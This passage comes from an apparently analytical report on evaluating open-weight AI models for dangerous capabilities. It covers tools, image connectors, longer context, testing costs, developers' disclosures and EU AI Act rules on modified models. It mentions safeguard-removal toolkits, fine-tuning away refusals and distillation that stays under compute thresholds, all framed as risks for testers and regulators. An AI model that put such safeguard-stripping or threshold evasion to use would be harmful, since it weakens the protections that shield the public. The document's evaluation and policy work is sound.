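Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, found out where such losses come from by adding the parts of a tool system one at a time. On arithmetic word problems padded with distracting text, Qwen3-32B scored:

| Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No tools | 91.4% |
| Prompt in the format for tool calls, but no tools | 78.6% |
| Tool calls that return nothing useful | 50.9% |
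| Working calculator | 75.8% |

The format and the process of calling the calculator lowered the score by 40 points, and the calculator itself added back about 25. Part of the 40-point drop may be artificial, since useless replies could mislead a model in a way that a working tool wouldn't. The overall loss is still real, and a developer that tested the model only with a calculator would have underestimated it by 16 points.

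Extending a model's context can do similar harm. Xu and colleagues' extended models averaged about 61 to 62 on ordinary tests, close to the original's 61.5, but two other long-context Llama models averaged 37 and 41. Those two started from an earlier Llama release, which may explain some of the gap. Still, a developer whose extension lowered scores substantially would be testing a damaged copy of its model.

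To check the assumption, the developer can give the fullest version questions that the shipped model answers correctly. If it gets noticeably more of them wrong, something is interfering. A better prompt may fix the problem. In Paturi and colleagues' study, adding one sentence about when to use the tool raised one model's score from 23.4% to 64.4%. If a better prompt isn't enough, the developer should test versions with fewer modifications and use the highest score, because an attacker can switch off a tool that gets in the way.

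Image input is easier to check if the developer trains only a connector and leaves the language model frozen, as Lee and colleagues did. The model then uses the same weights as before to answer questions without pictures, so the connector can't lower its scores on them.

### When a test is worth running

The earlier rule for severe but unlikely changes set the expected harm against the cost of the test, *C*, and left out delay and false alarms. To include them, let *d* be the chance that the test stops a dangerous release that the shipped-only test would have allowed, and *H* the harm avoided. Let *L* be the benefit lost through delay, *f* the chance of a false alarm, and *B* the benefit lost if the developer withholds a safe model. The test is worth running if

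d × H > C + L + f × B.

Suppose *d* is 0.5% and *H* is $2 billion, so the test is worth $10 million on average. It costs $300,000 and delays the release by two weeks, at $1 million a week. The chance of a false alarm is 2%, and withholding a safe model would lose $100 million. The right-hand side is then

$0.3 million + $2 million + $2 million = $4.3 million,

so the developer should run the test. If *d* were only 0.1%, the test would be worth $2 million and the developer should skip it. The break-even point is about 0.2%.

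Now suppose the developer screens first, at a cost of $30,000 and two days. The screen clears 80% of models but misses one dangerous model in ten. Only the remaining 20% need the full test:

| | Full test every time | Screen first |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm avoided | $10 million | $9 million |
| Testing and delay | $2.3 million | about $0.8 million |
| False alarms | $2 million | $2 million |
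| Net benefit | $5.7 million | about $6.2 million |

Screening is only slightly better in this example, and it would be worse if it missed two dangerous models in ten. False alarms here cost far more than the test itself, so a developer that runs too few repeats to save money may lose more than it saves.

All these numbers are invented. In a real calculation, *H* should count only marginal harm, so *H* is much smaller if a rival will publish an equally dangerous model in three months.

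### Who could pay

The developer pays for the test and the delay, while most of the harm it prevents would have fallen on other people. A test can therefore lose the company money even when it is worth running for society as a whole.

For the example model's developer, even $1 million of building and testing would add less than 3% to the training bill. For a university group that spent $100,000 on a model, a single $9,500 test would be a heavy cost. *The Price of Progress* (2025) warns that rising evaluation costs already burden small academic groups. But a model that cheap will usually be far below the danger threshold, so a screening test should be enough. Dombrowski and colleagues designed their free toolkit to remove the safeguards from models of up to about 300 billion parameters on a single machine with eight H100 processors. At $3 an hour per processor, the machine would cost $24 an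 hour.

Developers would spend less if they shared testing tools and results instead of each building everything themselves. Setting up one agent benchmark used to take a person about a week, and a shared system cut that to hours. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers a common format and public store for results, so a developer can look up an older model's score instead of paying to measure it again. The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested shared libraries of tasks for human trials. For retrofits, the most useful things to share would be a good scaffold and a tested method for attaching an image encoder. Some of this material has to stay restricted, because attackers could also use a scaffold that is good at cyberattacks.

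Government institutes or a fund that all the large developers pay into could cover the human trials, as METR suggests. Government testers could also keep the dangerous scaffolds and question sets secure and use them on many companies' models, but they would need enough access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access and little time. It defines three levels of access, from sending prompts to full access to the model's internals. Testers can test a scaffold by sending prompts, but they need the weights to train an image connector. A developer that is about to publish its weights has less reason than most to refuse to share them with testers, provided the testers can keep them secure until release.

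### Testing soon after release

METR proposes running human trials about twice a year, separately from individual launches, and tightening a model's safeguards if a trial reveals a problem. This approach requires that the developer can still make changes, and METR says it does not work for releases that nobody can roll back.

Testing an open-weight model after release can't undo the release, but it can warn software companies and laboratories about a new danger and help the developer set the safety margin for its next model. It can also cover scaffolds that didn't exist at release, since outsiders may take months to build good tools around a model.

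A staged release, like Z.AI's for GLM-5.3, leaves time for slower tests before the weights are public. If the developer hosts the model in the meantime, customers get many of its benefits and the delay does less harm, though people who need to run the model privately would have to wait. An eight-week trial could fit into that period if its organisers had already recruited the participants.

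## What open-weight developers test and report

OpenAI's account of gpt-oss is unusually detailed. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, compared eight companies' descriptions of their elicitation for one model each. It took its standard from the European Union's Code of Practice, under which elicitation methods should match a model's expected use and the abilities of people who might misuse it.

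Anthropic reported giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 tools in its biology and cybersecurity tests, and testing versions without refusals in biology. OpenAI reported giving GPT-5 tools in cybersecurity tests and counting success over 12 attempts. Google DeepMind reported using scaffolds with Gemini 2.5 Pro and allowing 10 to 50 attempts at cybersecurity tasks. The Institute entered "Not Mentioned" for the other five models: Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1, Z.AI's GLM-4.6, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and xAI's Grok-4.

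The three models with detailed entries are closed, while Llama 4, R1 and GLM-4.6, which have public weights, lack detailed entries. The companies that described the most elicitation were therefore the ones that could still add safeguards after launch. Openness doesn't fully explain the difference, since Qwen3-Max and Grok-4 were also closed and lack detailed entries.

"Not Mentioned" means only that a company didn't explain how it elicited the model's best performance. The company may still have tested its model for dangers and published the scores. The comparison doesn't cover Google's open Gemma models or gpt-oss, because the Institute looked at Gemini and GPT-5 instead. The Institute also left out Mistral, NVIDIA and Moonshot, the company behind Kimi.

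The entry for Meta is the most out of date, because Meta has since replaced both its models and its safety framework.

### Meta's framework and its successors

Meta's first policy on severe risks was its *Frontier AI Framework*. In April 2026, Meta announced a stricter successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), and said that the new standards would apply to open releases as well as closed ones. The new framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. By October, Meta was using a third name, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, so the April text is a good guide to what Meta had promised when it released an open model in August, but a less certain one for its October release.

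Several of the April promises concern modified models. Meta says it typically tests a version of the model from before it applies safeguards, which is the right baseline for open weights because users can remove the safeguards. It aims for "maximum elicitation", testing the model as part of a system with the scaffolds and tools "available for the proposed deployment scenario". It also says its tests account for how the model's capabilities might be enhanced.

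How much testing Meta has promised depends on what "available" means. Meta decides which tools users get when it hosts a model, but when it publishes the weights, the available tools arguably include every scaffold that anyone has put online. On that broad reading, Meta has promised to test its open models with the best public scaffolds, and perhaps with other retrofits. A narrow reading would cover only the tools Meta ships.

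Another part of the framework fits the narrow reading better. Meta says it will publish a new report, where appropriate, when it releases an existing model with changes that materially increase its dangerous capabilities. Its examples of such changes include adding agent scaffolds, code execution, biological analysis tools and vision. Moving a model from closed to open release is also a reason to update a report. But the rule doesn't apply when an outsider attaches an image encoder to one of Meta's open models, because Meta hasn't released the modified model.

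The examples still weaken the case for ignoring retrofits. Meta accepts that adding vision or a scaffold to a model could change its assessment of that model, and the same addition could also change the assessment when someone else makes it.

Meta has followed this approach with closed models. It built a version of Muse Spark, its main model family, that coordinates several agents while answering a question, and then reran its danger tests. According to the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, the new version stayed at the same risk levels as the original. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* also describes tests that took account of the new things the update allowed the model to do.

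### Muse Glimmer: one domain tested, two inferred

In August 2026, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model it trained from Muse Spark to run on home computers. Unsloth, a company that makes software for running and fine-tuning models, reproduces Meta's model card on its page *Muse Glimmer 30B*. Muse Glimmer accepts images, uses tools, and has a context window of at least 131,072 tokens, so the released version already includes most of what an outsider might have added.

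Longer context is the main retrofit left, and Muse Glimmer's design may make it easier than usual. In 39 of the model's 52 layers, each token can draw only on the 2,048 tokens around it, and only those layers use rotary position encoding. The other 13 layers draw on the whole text without rotary encoding. A longer text therefore never produces rotations outside the range seen in training, so the model avoids the problem that position interpolation was invented to solve. The 13 layers could still perform poorly on texts longer than those they were trained on.

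Meta wrote that Muse Glimmer fell outside its framework because it was generally less capable than Muse Spark, but assessed the model anyway "as a matter of prudence". The exclusion is a weakness in the framework because, if Meta measures open models against its best closed one, a stronger closed model could put more open models out of scope without making any of them safer.

For chemistry and biology, Meta ran six published tests and compared Muse Glimmer with two open models of similar size and with Kimi K3, a much stronger one:

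| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 41.5% | 50.6% | 45.9% | 58.9% |
| Human pathogens | 52.3% | 54.0% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
| Virology | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% |
| Hazardous biology knowledge | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% |
| Hazardous chemistry knowledge | 75.2% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 84.2% |
| ProtocolQA | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% |

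Meta used the marginal-risk argument when it concluded that Muse Glimmer's release was unlikely to enable new threats, because the model was roughly in line with others of its size and weaker than larger open ones. Meta also ran its own tests of the obstacles that hold back real attackers, and these too resulted in a rating of "moderate or lower".

The scores mostly support the comparison, but Muse Glimmer trails Kimi K3 by only 1.7 points on ProtocolQA. If Meta used the same 108 protocols as OpenAI, that gap is less than two questions. Muse Glimmer also beats the expert scores that Reflection reported for the molecular biology, pathogen and virology tests, though the virology questions may have differed. Meta's separate tests of the obstacles attackers would face therefore matter more to its rating than these six scores.

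The card doesn't state whether the models in these six tests had a search tool, or whether the virology test included its pictures. Tools could have changed the ranking, as they did for the two DeepSeek V4 models in Wang and colleagues' protein-design study. For its methods, Meta refers readers to its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), which includes tests in which Muse Spark worked as an agent. But that report dates from April, so it can't show which settings Meta used for Muse Glimmer in August.

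Meta reported much more about tools when it measured how useful the model was. Muse Glimmer scored 76.0% on programming tasks and 51.7% on command-line tasks, and Meta advertised that the model works in two outside scaffolds, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent. Meta could reasonably have gone on to run a command-line cybersecurity test in one of them.

Meta instead inferred Muse Glimmer's cybersecurity rating from that of Muse Spark 1.0, which had been rated moderate or lower, because Muse Glimmer is "broadly weaker". It used the same reasoning for loss of control. Both ratings therefore depend on the quality of the tests of Muse Spark 1.0, and a "broadly" weaker model could still do better on some tasks.

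Outside tests give the cybersecurity stand-in some support. Irregular, a security company, reports in *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the first Muse Spark solved four of six hard or expert-level single tasks at least once. The model could scout a target and sometimes break in, but it didn't reliably combine these steps into a complete attack.

That is reassuring for a smaller model used in the same way. However, a good scaffold helps a model keep track of steps and connect them. If a better scaffold helped Muse Spark 1.0 finish an attack, the ceiling for Muse Glimmer would rise too, and finding out how far would require testing one of the two models again.

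### Muse Spark Open: the report comes after the weights

Meta still publishes some of its large models, but not all. In early September, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company wouldn't say whether it would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.3. On 15 October, Meta published an older version, 1.2, as Muse Spark Open. It is keeping its more advanced Muse Wonder closed for security and performance reasons, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

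Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, image input, and a million-token context window. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 816 gigabytes, so two desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold them. In one demonstration, the model ran on such machines, operated video-editing software, and went through footage frame by frame. It was therefore using tools and images together with no hosting provider monitoring it.

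*Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (PyTorch, 2026) reports that the weights also came with ready-made support for further training, including reinforcement learning. PyTorch is a software library that many researchers use to build and train models. Given the support for further training, Meta could foresee that users would fine-tune the model.

Meta writes in its announcement that it evaluated the model for the most severe risks and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". It also says that open weights raise their own considerations, so it gave the model extra safety training. Meta put detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report "soon". In the announcement itself, Meta doesn't describe a test in which it trained the model to be dangerous, or say which tools the tests for severe risks used.

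Extra safety training helps against casual misuse but much less against someone who can retrain the model, so the most important test result for an open release is the one from before the developer adds safeguards.

The previous version gives some cause for concern, because Meta could not rule out high risk from the closed Muse Spark 1.1 in either chemistry and biology or cybersecurity before it applied safeguards. Version 1.2 is presumably at least as capable. Meta may have tested it more thoroughly and found that it fell below the high level, or it may have decided that the new safeguards were hard enough to remove. Readers can't tell from the announcement which it was, and the second conclusion would need evidence from tampering tests.

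In its April framework, Meta promised to publish a report "in a timely manner" around each release, which allows the report to come after the weights. A late report does limited harm for a hosted model, because a reader who finds a mistake can still get the company to make changes. Anyone who noticed a missing test in the full report on Muse Spark Open would do so after people had downloaded the model.

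### Google, Z.AI and DeepSeek

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) aims to identify the capability levels at which a frontier model could pose severe risk "without additional mitigations". Like Meta's tests before safeguards, this approach suits open-weight models. But the framework is about frontier models, and the models in Gemma 4, Google's current open family, are much smaller.

The Gemma 4 models already include much of what outsiders once had to add. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* says that they accept images and that the family offers context windows of up to 256,000 tokens. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* promotes the larger models for coding assistants and agents, and the smallest for phones with no internet connection. A safety test that covered the full shipped configuration would therefore need images, long inputs and a scaffold. For these models, testing as shipped would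 be nearly the same as testing with retrofits.

In 2025, the Institute found no description of elicitation for Z.AI's GLM-4.6. Since then, the company has released GLM-5.3 in stages and helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, which asks developers to consider what modified versions could do. Outsiders have added image input to its text-only GLM-5.2, so Z.AI has had more reason than Google or Meta to consider this modification.

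Like Meta, DeepSeek tested its tools carefully for ordinary work. It compared scaffolds on harmless agent tasks for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so it could run a set of cybersecurity tasks through the same scaffolds with modest extra effort.

### Comparing the releases

The table covers releases for which the developer's documents or the Institute's comparison describe the testing. "Not reported" means the named document doesn't mention the feature, though the developer may have tested it.

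| Release and document | Danger tests | Tools | Images | Context beyond the shipped window | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI's paper) | Biology and cybersecurity | Browser, terminal | No | Not reported | Yes, to remove refusals and add skill |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta's card) | Chemistry and biology; other ratings inferred | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
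| Muse Spark Open (Meta's announcement) | Most severe risks in its framework | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | For safety only |
| Llama 4 (Institute) | Not compared | Not reported | Not compared | Not compared | Not reported |
| DeepSeek R1 (Institute) | Not compared | Not reported | Not compared | Not compared | Not reported |
| GLM-4.6 (Institute) | Not compared | Not reported | Not compared | Not compared | Not reported |

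Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open ship with image input, so unlike a text-only model, neither needs an added encoder to process images. For these two models, an empty cell in the image column means it is unclear whether Meta used images when testing for dangerous capabilities.

In the table, only Wallace and colleagues report training a model to be more dangerous. But they used only tools that gpt-oss already supported, so the table shows no developer adding an input that its model lacked.

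Reflection's report on Beam falls between OpenAI's and Meta's in its level of detail. It states Reflection's choices about images, context and scaffolds, so readers can decide whether they agree with them. If Meta had added two sentences about such choices to Muse Glimmer's card, readers would know whether the model's virology score of 37.0% came from a test that included images.

### Tests by outsiders

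Other people's tests fill some of the gaps. Competitors run some of them, because a developer that argues from marginal risk needs scores for rival models. Researchers and government agencies run others:

| Tester | Open models tested | Task | What the testers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 27B, Kimi K3 | Six chemistry and biology tests | Not reported |
| Reflection | 12 models, including gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.6 | Biology questions and DNA design | No images in virology; a scaffold for DNA design |
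| Wang and colleagues | Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8 Max and two DeepSeek V4 models | Harmful protein design | Biological design software and up to four rounds of revision |
| Government agencies | Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 | Attack on a simulated company network | Initial access to the network |

A competitor's score is a weak substitute for a developer's own test. Meta had no reason to find the best prompts for Gemma 4 or Kimi K3, so it may have underestimated them. That would make Muse Glimmer look riskier by comparison, so its conclusion about marginal risk is fairly safe from this error. But Meta's figure of 43.5% could be a very inaccurate estimate of what Gemma 4 can do in virology.

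Meta also judged Muse Glimmer partly by comparing it with Kimi K3, which was already public. Any comparison with an earlier release can miss a danger that grows a little with each release.

Wang and colleagues ran the same models with and without added software, and so came closest to the experiment that developers leave out. But their study covered only protein design, and anyone could already download most of those models when the results appeared.

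In their network test, the agencies gave the models initial access, which is sensible if the testers want to know what happens after a stolen password or a successful phishing email. The result therefore doesn't measure a model's chance of carrying out a whole attack from the outside. It might also understate how well the models would perform the later steps in a scaffold built for the purpose. The same may be true of Muse Spark's difficulty in joining steps together.

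These testers chose models that were already prominent, which is a reasonable use of limited staff. But a modified copy of a less prominent model could go untested for a long time. An image-capable version built by a small team, or a model retrained by a biology company, would be tested only after it attracted attention.

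## European Union rules on modified models

Most of these developers chose which versions of their models to test, but in the European Union, the AI Act limits that choice for the most capable models. Its rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission enforces them through its AI Office.

### An open licence gives no exemption

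The Act places its heaviest duties on providers of systemic-risk models, which are general-purpose models with capabilities that match those of the most advanced ones. It presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Training the example model took 1.8 × 10^25, so its developer would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model would exceed the threshold, which could be before training starts. The developer would also have to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

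Publishing the weights doesn't remove these duties. The European Commission says in its FAQ that open-source providers can skip some obligations, such as technical documentation for the authorities, but only if the model has no systemic risk.

The developer's location doesn't determine whether the rules apply. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that uploads its model's weights to a public site is the provider, not the site that hosts them. If the developer clearly excludes the Union market and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, that other company becomes the model's provider.

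A developer can also argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, despite the compute used to train it. In paragraph 35 of the guidelines, the Commission strongly advises developers making this argument to include any information that bears on capability, such as input and output modalities, expected tool use and expected context length. The Commission therefore accepts that all three retrofits discussed here can affect a model's capability. But the paragraph covers only this procedure, and the Commission doesn't tell developers there to test a model with types of input it doesn't support.

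### What the Code of Practice asks developers to assess

Developers can comply with the Act by following the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts led the drafting over nine months, with comments from companies and civil society. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies, and can expect more questions from the AI Office.

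The part on systemic risk is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. In recital (b), signatories recognise that a risk assessment should consider not only the model but also the surrounding system architecture, other software the model may be built into, and the computing power it will have at inference time (when it is running), as far as the developer can reasonably foresee them. A scaffold is clearly "other software", and an image encoder fits "system architecture" fairly well. The recital helps readers interpret the Code's commitments but isn't a commitment itself.

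Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of risk that developers must consider, including a model's ability to process images and other kinds of input, its ability to use tools, its access to tools, how the developer releases it, and how easily someone could remove its safeguards. Context length isn't on the list, but the list isn't presented as complete.

Measure 4.1 requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for capability improvements after the assessment, weak elicitation during it, and people getting around safeguards. It only has to be "appropriate", and the Code sets no number.

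Under Measure 7.2, the developer must give the AI Office a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable and describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For the example model, an obvious candidate is somebody adding image input.

Appendix 3.2, on elicitation, is the most specific of these provisions. The developer's elicitation methods must at least match those of the people who might misuse the model. They must also match the model's expected use, for example with equivalent scaffolds or tools. Expected use includes systems that the developer plans or is considering. It also includes systems that already use similar models, if the developer knows about them and can't rule out similar use of its own model.

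### Whether the developer has to build the retrofit

The Code comes close to requiring developers to test open-weight models with tools. People already run similar models in scaffolds, and a developer that publishes a model's weights can't rule out that people will do the same with that model. A developer that tested the example model only without tools would struggle to show that it had followed Appendix 3.2.

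The case for image input is weaker but still reasonable. Developers must run evaluations "in the modalities relevant to the systemic risk". Laboratory work involves looking at things, so images are relevant to biological risk even if the model can't yet accept them. The Code also defines elicitation as technical work that enhances a model in order to measure the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". An attacker could attain image input by training an image connector for about $500.

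A developer could reply that elicitation brings out abilities a model already has, while attaching an encoder creates a different product. It could add that Lee and colleagues' version of GLM-5.2 was an experiment and doesn't prove that anyone uses such a system. Neither reply is very convincing from a developer that knows its users want image input, but the Code's wording doesn't settle the matter.

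Longer context has the least support in the text. It would be covered mainly by the requirement to match what misusers can do, or by the recital's reference to computing resources, since long inputs take more computing.

The Code also allows evidence other than a test of the modified model. Model evaluation is one of five parts of risk analysis, along with gathering general information, modelling how harm could come about, estimating its probability and severity, and monitoring the model after release. A developer could use a similar model to estimate the effect of image input and cover the uncertainty with its safety margin. The Code accepts less advanced methods where they can "conclusively" rule out a systemic risk, which should be possible for a model far below the danger threshold.

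There is also a formal version of the stand-in method. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if:

- the reference model has been through the full risk assessment, or was on the market before the Code appeared, and the developer knows enough about its design and capabilities;
- the new model scores no higher on light benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor differences that don't materially raise the risk;
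- the developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and knows of no difference that could materially raise the risk.

This excuses the developer from using outside evaluators and from some later reporting, but the developer must still evaluate the model. The exemption is also harder to use when the developer's model is open-weight and the reference model is hosted, because outsiders can attach parts to the open model that they can't attach to the hosted one, and the developer knows this when it compares the two.

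A developer might try to avoid the test by listing image input as a condition that would undermine its justification and promising to reassess if somebody adds it. Measure 7.6 provides for such updates, and lists access to more tools and increased inference compute as examples of changes that can require a new report. This works well enough for a hosted model, because the developer can restrict access while it reconsiders.

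With open weights, the new report would come too late to prevent the release. Measure 4.2 seems to rule out this approach. Developers may go ahead only if the risks are acceptable. If they can reasonably foresee that the risks will "soon" stop being acceptable, they must address that first. InternVL's version of gpt-oss-20b appeared 21 days after the original, which is soon in the ordinary sense. On this reading, the developer needs some evidence before release that the risks would still be acceptable with image input, such as a test or an estimate with a large enough margin.

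The Code describes giving evaluators at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods, which is longer than InternVL took to publish its retrofit. A developer that builds the connector on an unfinished version of its model could therefore fit a simple image test into that time.

The reporting deadline is less well suited to open weights, because the AI Office could receive the detailed test results after thousands of people have downloaded the model. The Office should get the full report by the time of release, but can let a developer acting in good faith deliver it up to 15 business days late. The developer must still send an interim report without delay, with its justification and safety margin.

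### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act recognizes that outsiders may turn one model into another, but doesn't specify when they become the new model's provider. The European Commission explains this in its guidelines. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

A downstream modifier becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. For the example model, that is

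1.8 × 10^25 ÷ 3 = 6 × 10^24 operations.

Further training on 10 billion tokens would take

6 × 200 billion × 10 billion = 1.2 × 10^22 operations,

or 0.2% of the threshold. To reach the threshold, an outsider would have to train the model on 5 trillion tokens, at a cost of about $12.5 million on the earlier assumptions. The retrofits come nowhere near it:

| Change to the example model | Training operations | Share of the threshold |
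|---|---|---|
| Adding a scaffold and tools | 0 | 0% |
| Training an image connector | 2.4 × 10^20 | 0.004% |
| Further training on 10 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.2% |
| Extending context to a million tokens, low-budget method | about 4.6 × 10^22 | 0.8% |
| Extending context with 200 billion tokens of training | 2.4 × 10^23 | 4% |
| Further pretraining with half the original compute | 9 × 10^24 | 150% |

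The connector figure excludes the training of the image encoder, which someone else had already trained. Under the guidelines, when a developer builds existing weights into a model, the compute used to produce those weights counts towards the model's total. If the same rule applies to modifications, the encoder's training would also count. Training an encoder with 400 million parameters on a trillion image patches would add about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, or 0.04% of the threshold.

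That rule could matter for merging, which combines the weights of two models with almost no new training. If an outsider merged the example model with another model of the same size and training, the 1.8 × 10^25 operations used to train the second model would be three times the threshold. The outsider might then become a provider without training anything, while someone who added a powerful scaffold would not become one.

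If modifiers can't be expected to know how much compute the original developer used and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute one third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. If the example model's developer didn't disclose the amount of training data, the threshold for its modifiers could fall from 5 trillion tokens to about 2.8 trillion. The lower threshold might matter to a company planning a very large training run, but not to anyone adding a retrofit.

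Anyone who modifies a systemic-risk model using more than a third of its original training compute takes on the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission and assessing the risks. But large changes can build up without anyone passing that threshold. For example, two companies could each add training worth 20% of the original compute, with the second building on the model the first published. The resulting model would have had 40% more training than the original, but neither company would have passed the threshold.

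### Who is responsible for smaller changes

Paragraph 65 of the guidelines explains why large modifications shift responsibility to the modifier. When the original is a systemic-risk model, the Commission expects a change above the threshold to alter the risk significantly, in ways the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee". The modifier should therefore assess the changed risk.

Smaller changes may remain the original provider's concern, although the guidelines do not state this. That reading fits the rest of the system, because a developer has to assess its model continuously for as long as the model is in use, and the Code tells it to consider foreseeable software and architecture. If the original provider could ignore every change below the threshold, the rules for models would not require anyone to assess the example model with a scaffold or an image encoder.

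However, the effects of some small changes are also hard to foresee. Fine-tuning on a laboratory's private records, for example, takes little compute but is hard to assess in advance. The one-third figure is also only indicative. A small modification that made a model much more dangerous would be a significant change, so the modifier might become a provider despite using little compute.

The European Commission states the rule more firmly in its answers to common questions than in its guidelines. It says there that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than one third of the original model's training compute. A small company that modifies a model could reasonably conclude that the rules require nothing of it.

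It is also hard to predict what a small change will do. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an outside study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) knew of no technique that would let a provider calculate in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model, and they doubted that one would appear soon. Developers therefore have a good reason to build the most likely modifications and measure their effects.

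The rules treat the same change differently depending on who makes it:

| Change | Who assesses it under the rules for models |
|---|---|
| The developer adds image input and releases the new version | The developer, before release |
| An outsider adds a scaffold, image input or longer context | The original developer, as far as it could foresee the change (an inference) |
| An outsider uses more than one third of the original compute | The outsider |

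The first row follows from the Commission's view that anything a provider later does to its model is part of that model's lifecycle. Meta's framework makes a similar distinction.

The Act also has separate rules for AI systems, meaning products built around a model. These rules may apply to a hospital that adds image input to a model to read scans. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), a paper on reporting how fine-tuned models perform, explains that whoever substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. The original provider must tell the new one about known limitations and failure modes where relevant. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, adds that an ordinary system can become high-risk when somebody uses it for a new purpose.

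It isn't always clear which set of rules applies. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that the line between a model and a system is uncertain when a product has several components. A language model with an added image encoder could count as a new model, in which case the compute threshold decides who the provider is. It could also count as the old model inside a new system, in which case the system's purpose matters more. Neither classification would do much to stop an attacker, who won't register as a provider.

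### Criticism of the compute criterion

The Commission chose compute because providers can estimate it fairly easily. It made the threshold relative because the same extra training data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed number would treat models of different sizes unequally. It concedes that few modifications may meet the criterion today and that the approach may change.

For retrofits, the main problem with a compute threshold is that training compute doesn't measure what the modification enables a model to do. Adding a search tool takes no training, yet it could restore knowledge that the developer had filtered out of the training data. *Beyond Training* (2026), which examines how governments might regulate the running of models, finds that the EU's threshold imposes no duties based on inference compute. It also lists four ways to build a highly capable model under a training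 threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute when running the model. Attaching an image encoder from another model is an example of reusing parts.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), regulators also have no independent technical way to verify the training compute that developers report, or to detect whether developers have avoided a threshold through fine-tuning or distillation. In distillation, a model learns from another model's outputs. The Commission's guidelines don't count the compute used to train that other model, so an outsider could improve the example model with answers from a much stronger one and stay far below the one-third threshold.

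The 10^25 threshold for systemic risk has also drawn criticism. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement published with the chapter, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to update it or consider thresholds based on capability. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, as some have proposed, the example model would no longer be automatically classed as a systemic-risk model.

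The threshold of 10^25 operations may also be too high to cover some models that deserve testing. OpenAI used 2.1 million processor-hours to train gpt-oss-120b. If each processor averaged 400 trillion operations a second, the total was about 3 × 10^24 operations, well below the threshold. The Act therefore probably did not presume that gpt-oss-120b, the model with the most detailed public worst-case tests, posed a systemic risk, although the Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk if it is capable enough.

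Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest measuring how much a modified model's behaviour has changed. Testers could compare the original and modified models' scores across a range of abilities, or their answers to individual questions. An option that takes less work is to find features of the modification, such as the training method and the amount of data, that predict the change well. The researchers leave the threshold to policymakers. Measuring behaviour would be better than using compute alone, but a large change in behaviour isn't necessarily dangerous. A model retrained to write only poetry would differ greatly from the original and pose less risk.

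In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose combining a compute threshold with a check for new or increased risks. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, they would count jailbreaking as a substantial modification, but not connecting a model to a set of documents it can search. Their test would therefore cover removing a model's refusals, even at almost no cost. It might not cover using a search tool to restore filtered biology knowledge, unless the check for new risks overrode the exclusion for document search.

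They also want to divide the testing between the original developer, who would test the base model on standard benchmarks in a generic setting, and the modifier, who would test the adapted model in the setting where people will use it. This is one of the clearest legal arguments for requiring the developer to test only the shipped configuration. The division suits their examples, which include a maintenance assistant that relies on outdated manuals and an insurance chatbot that discriminates against customers. In both, the modifier is a business with a reason to avoid the harm, unlike the people who are the main concern of dangerous capability assessments.

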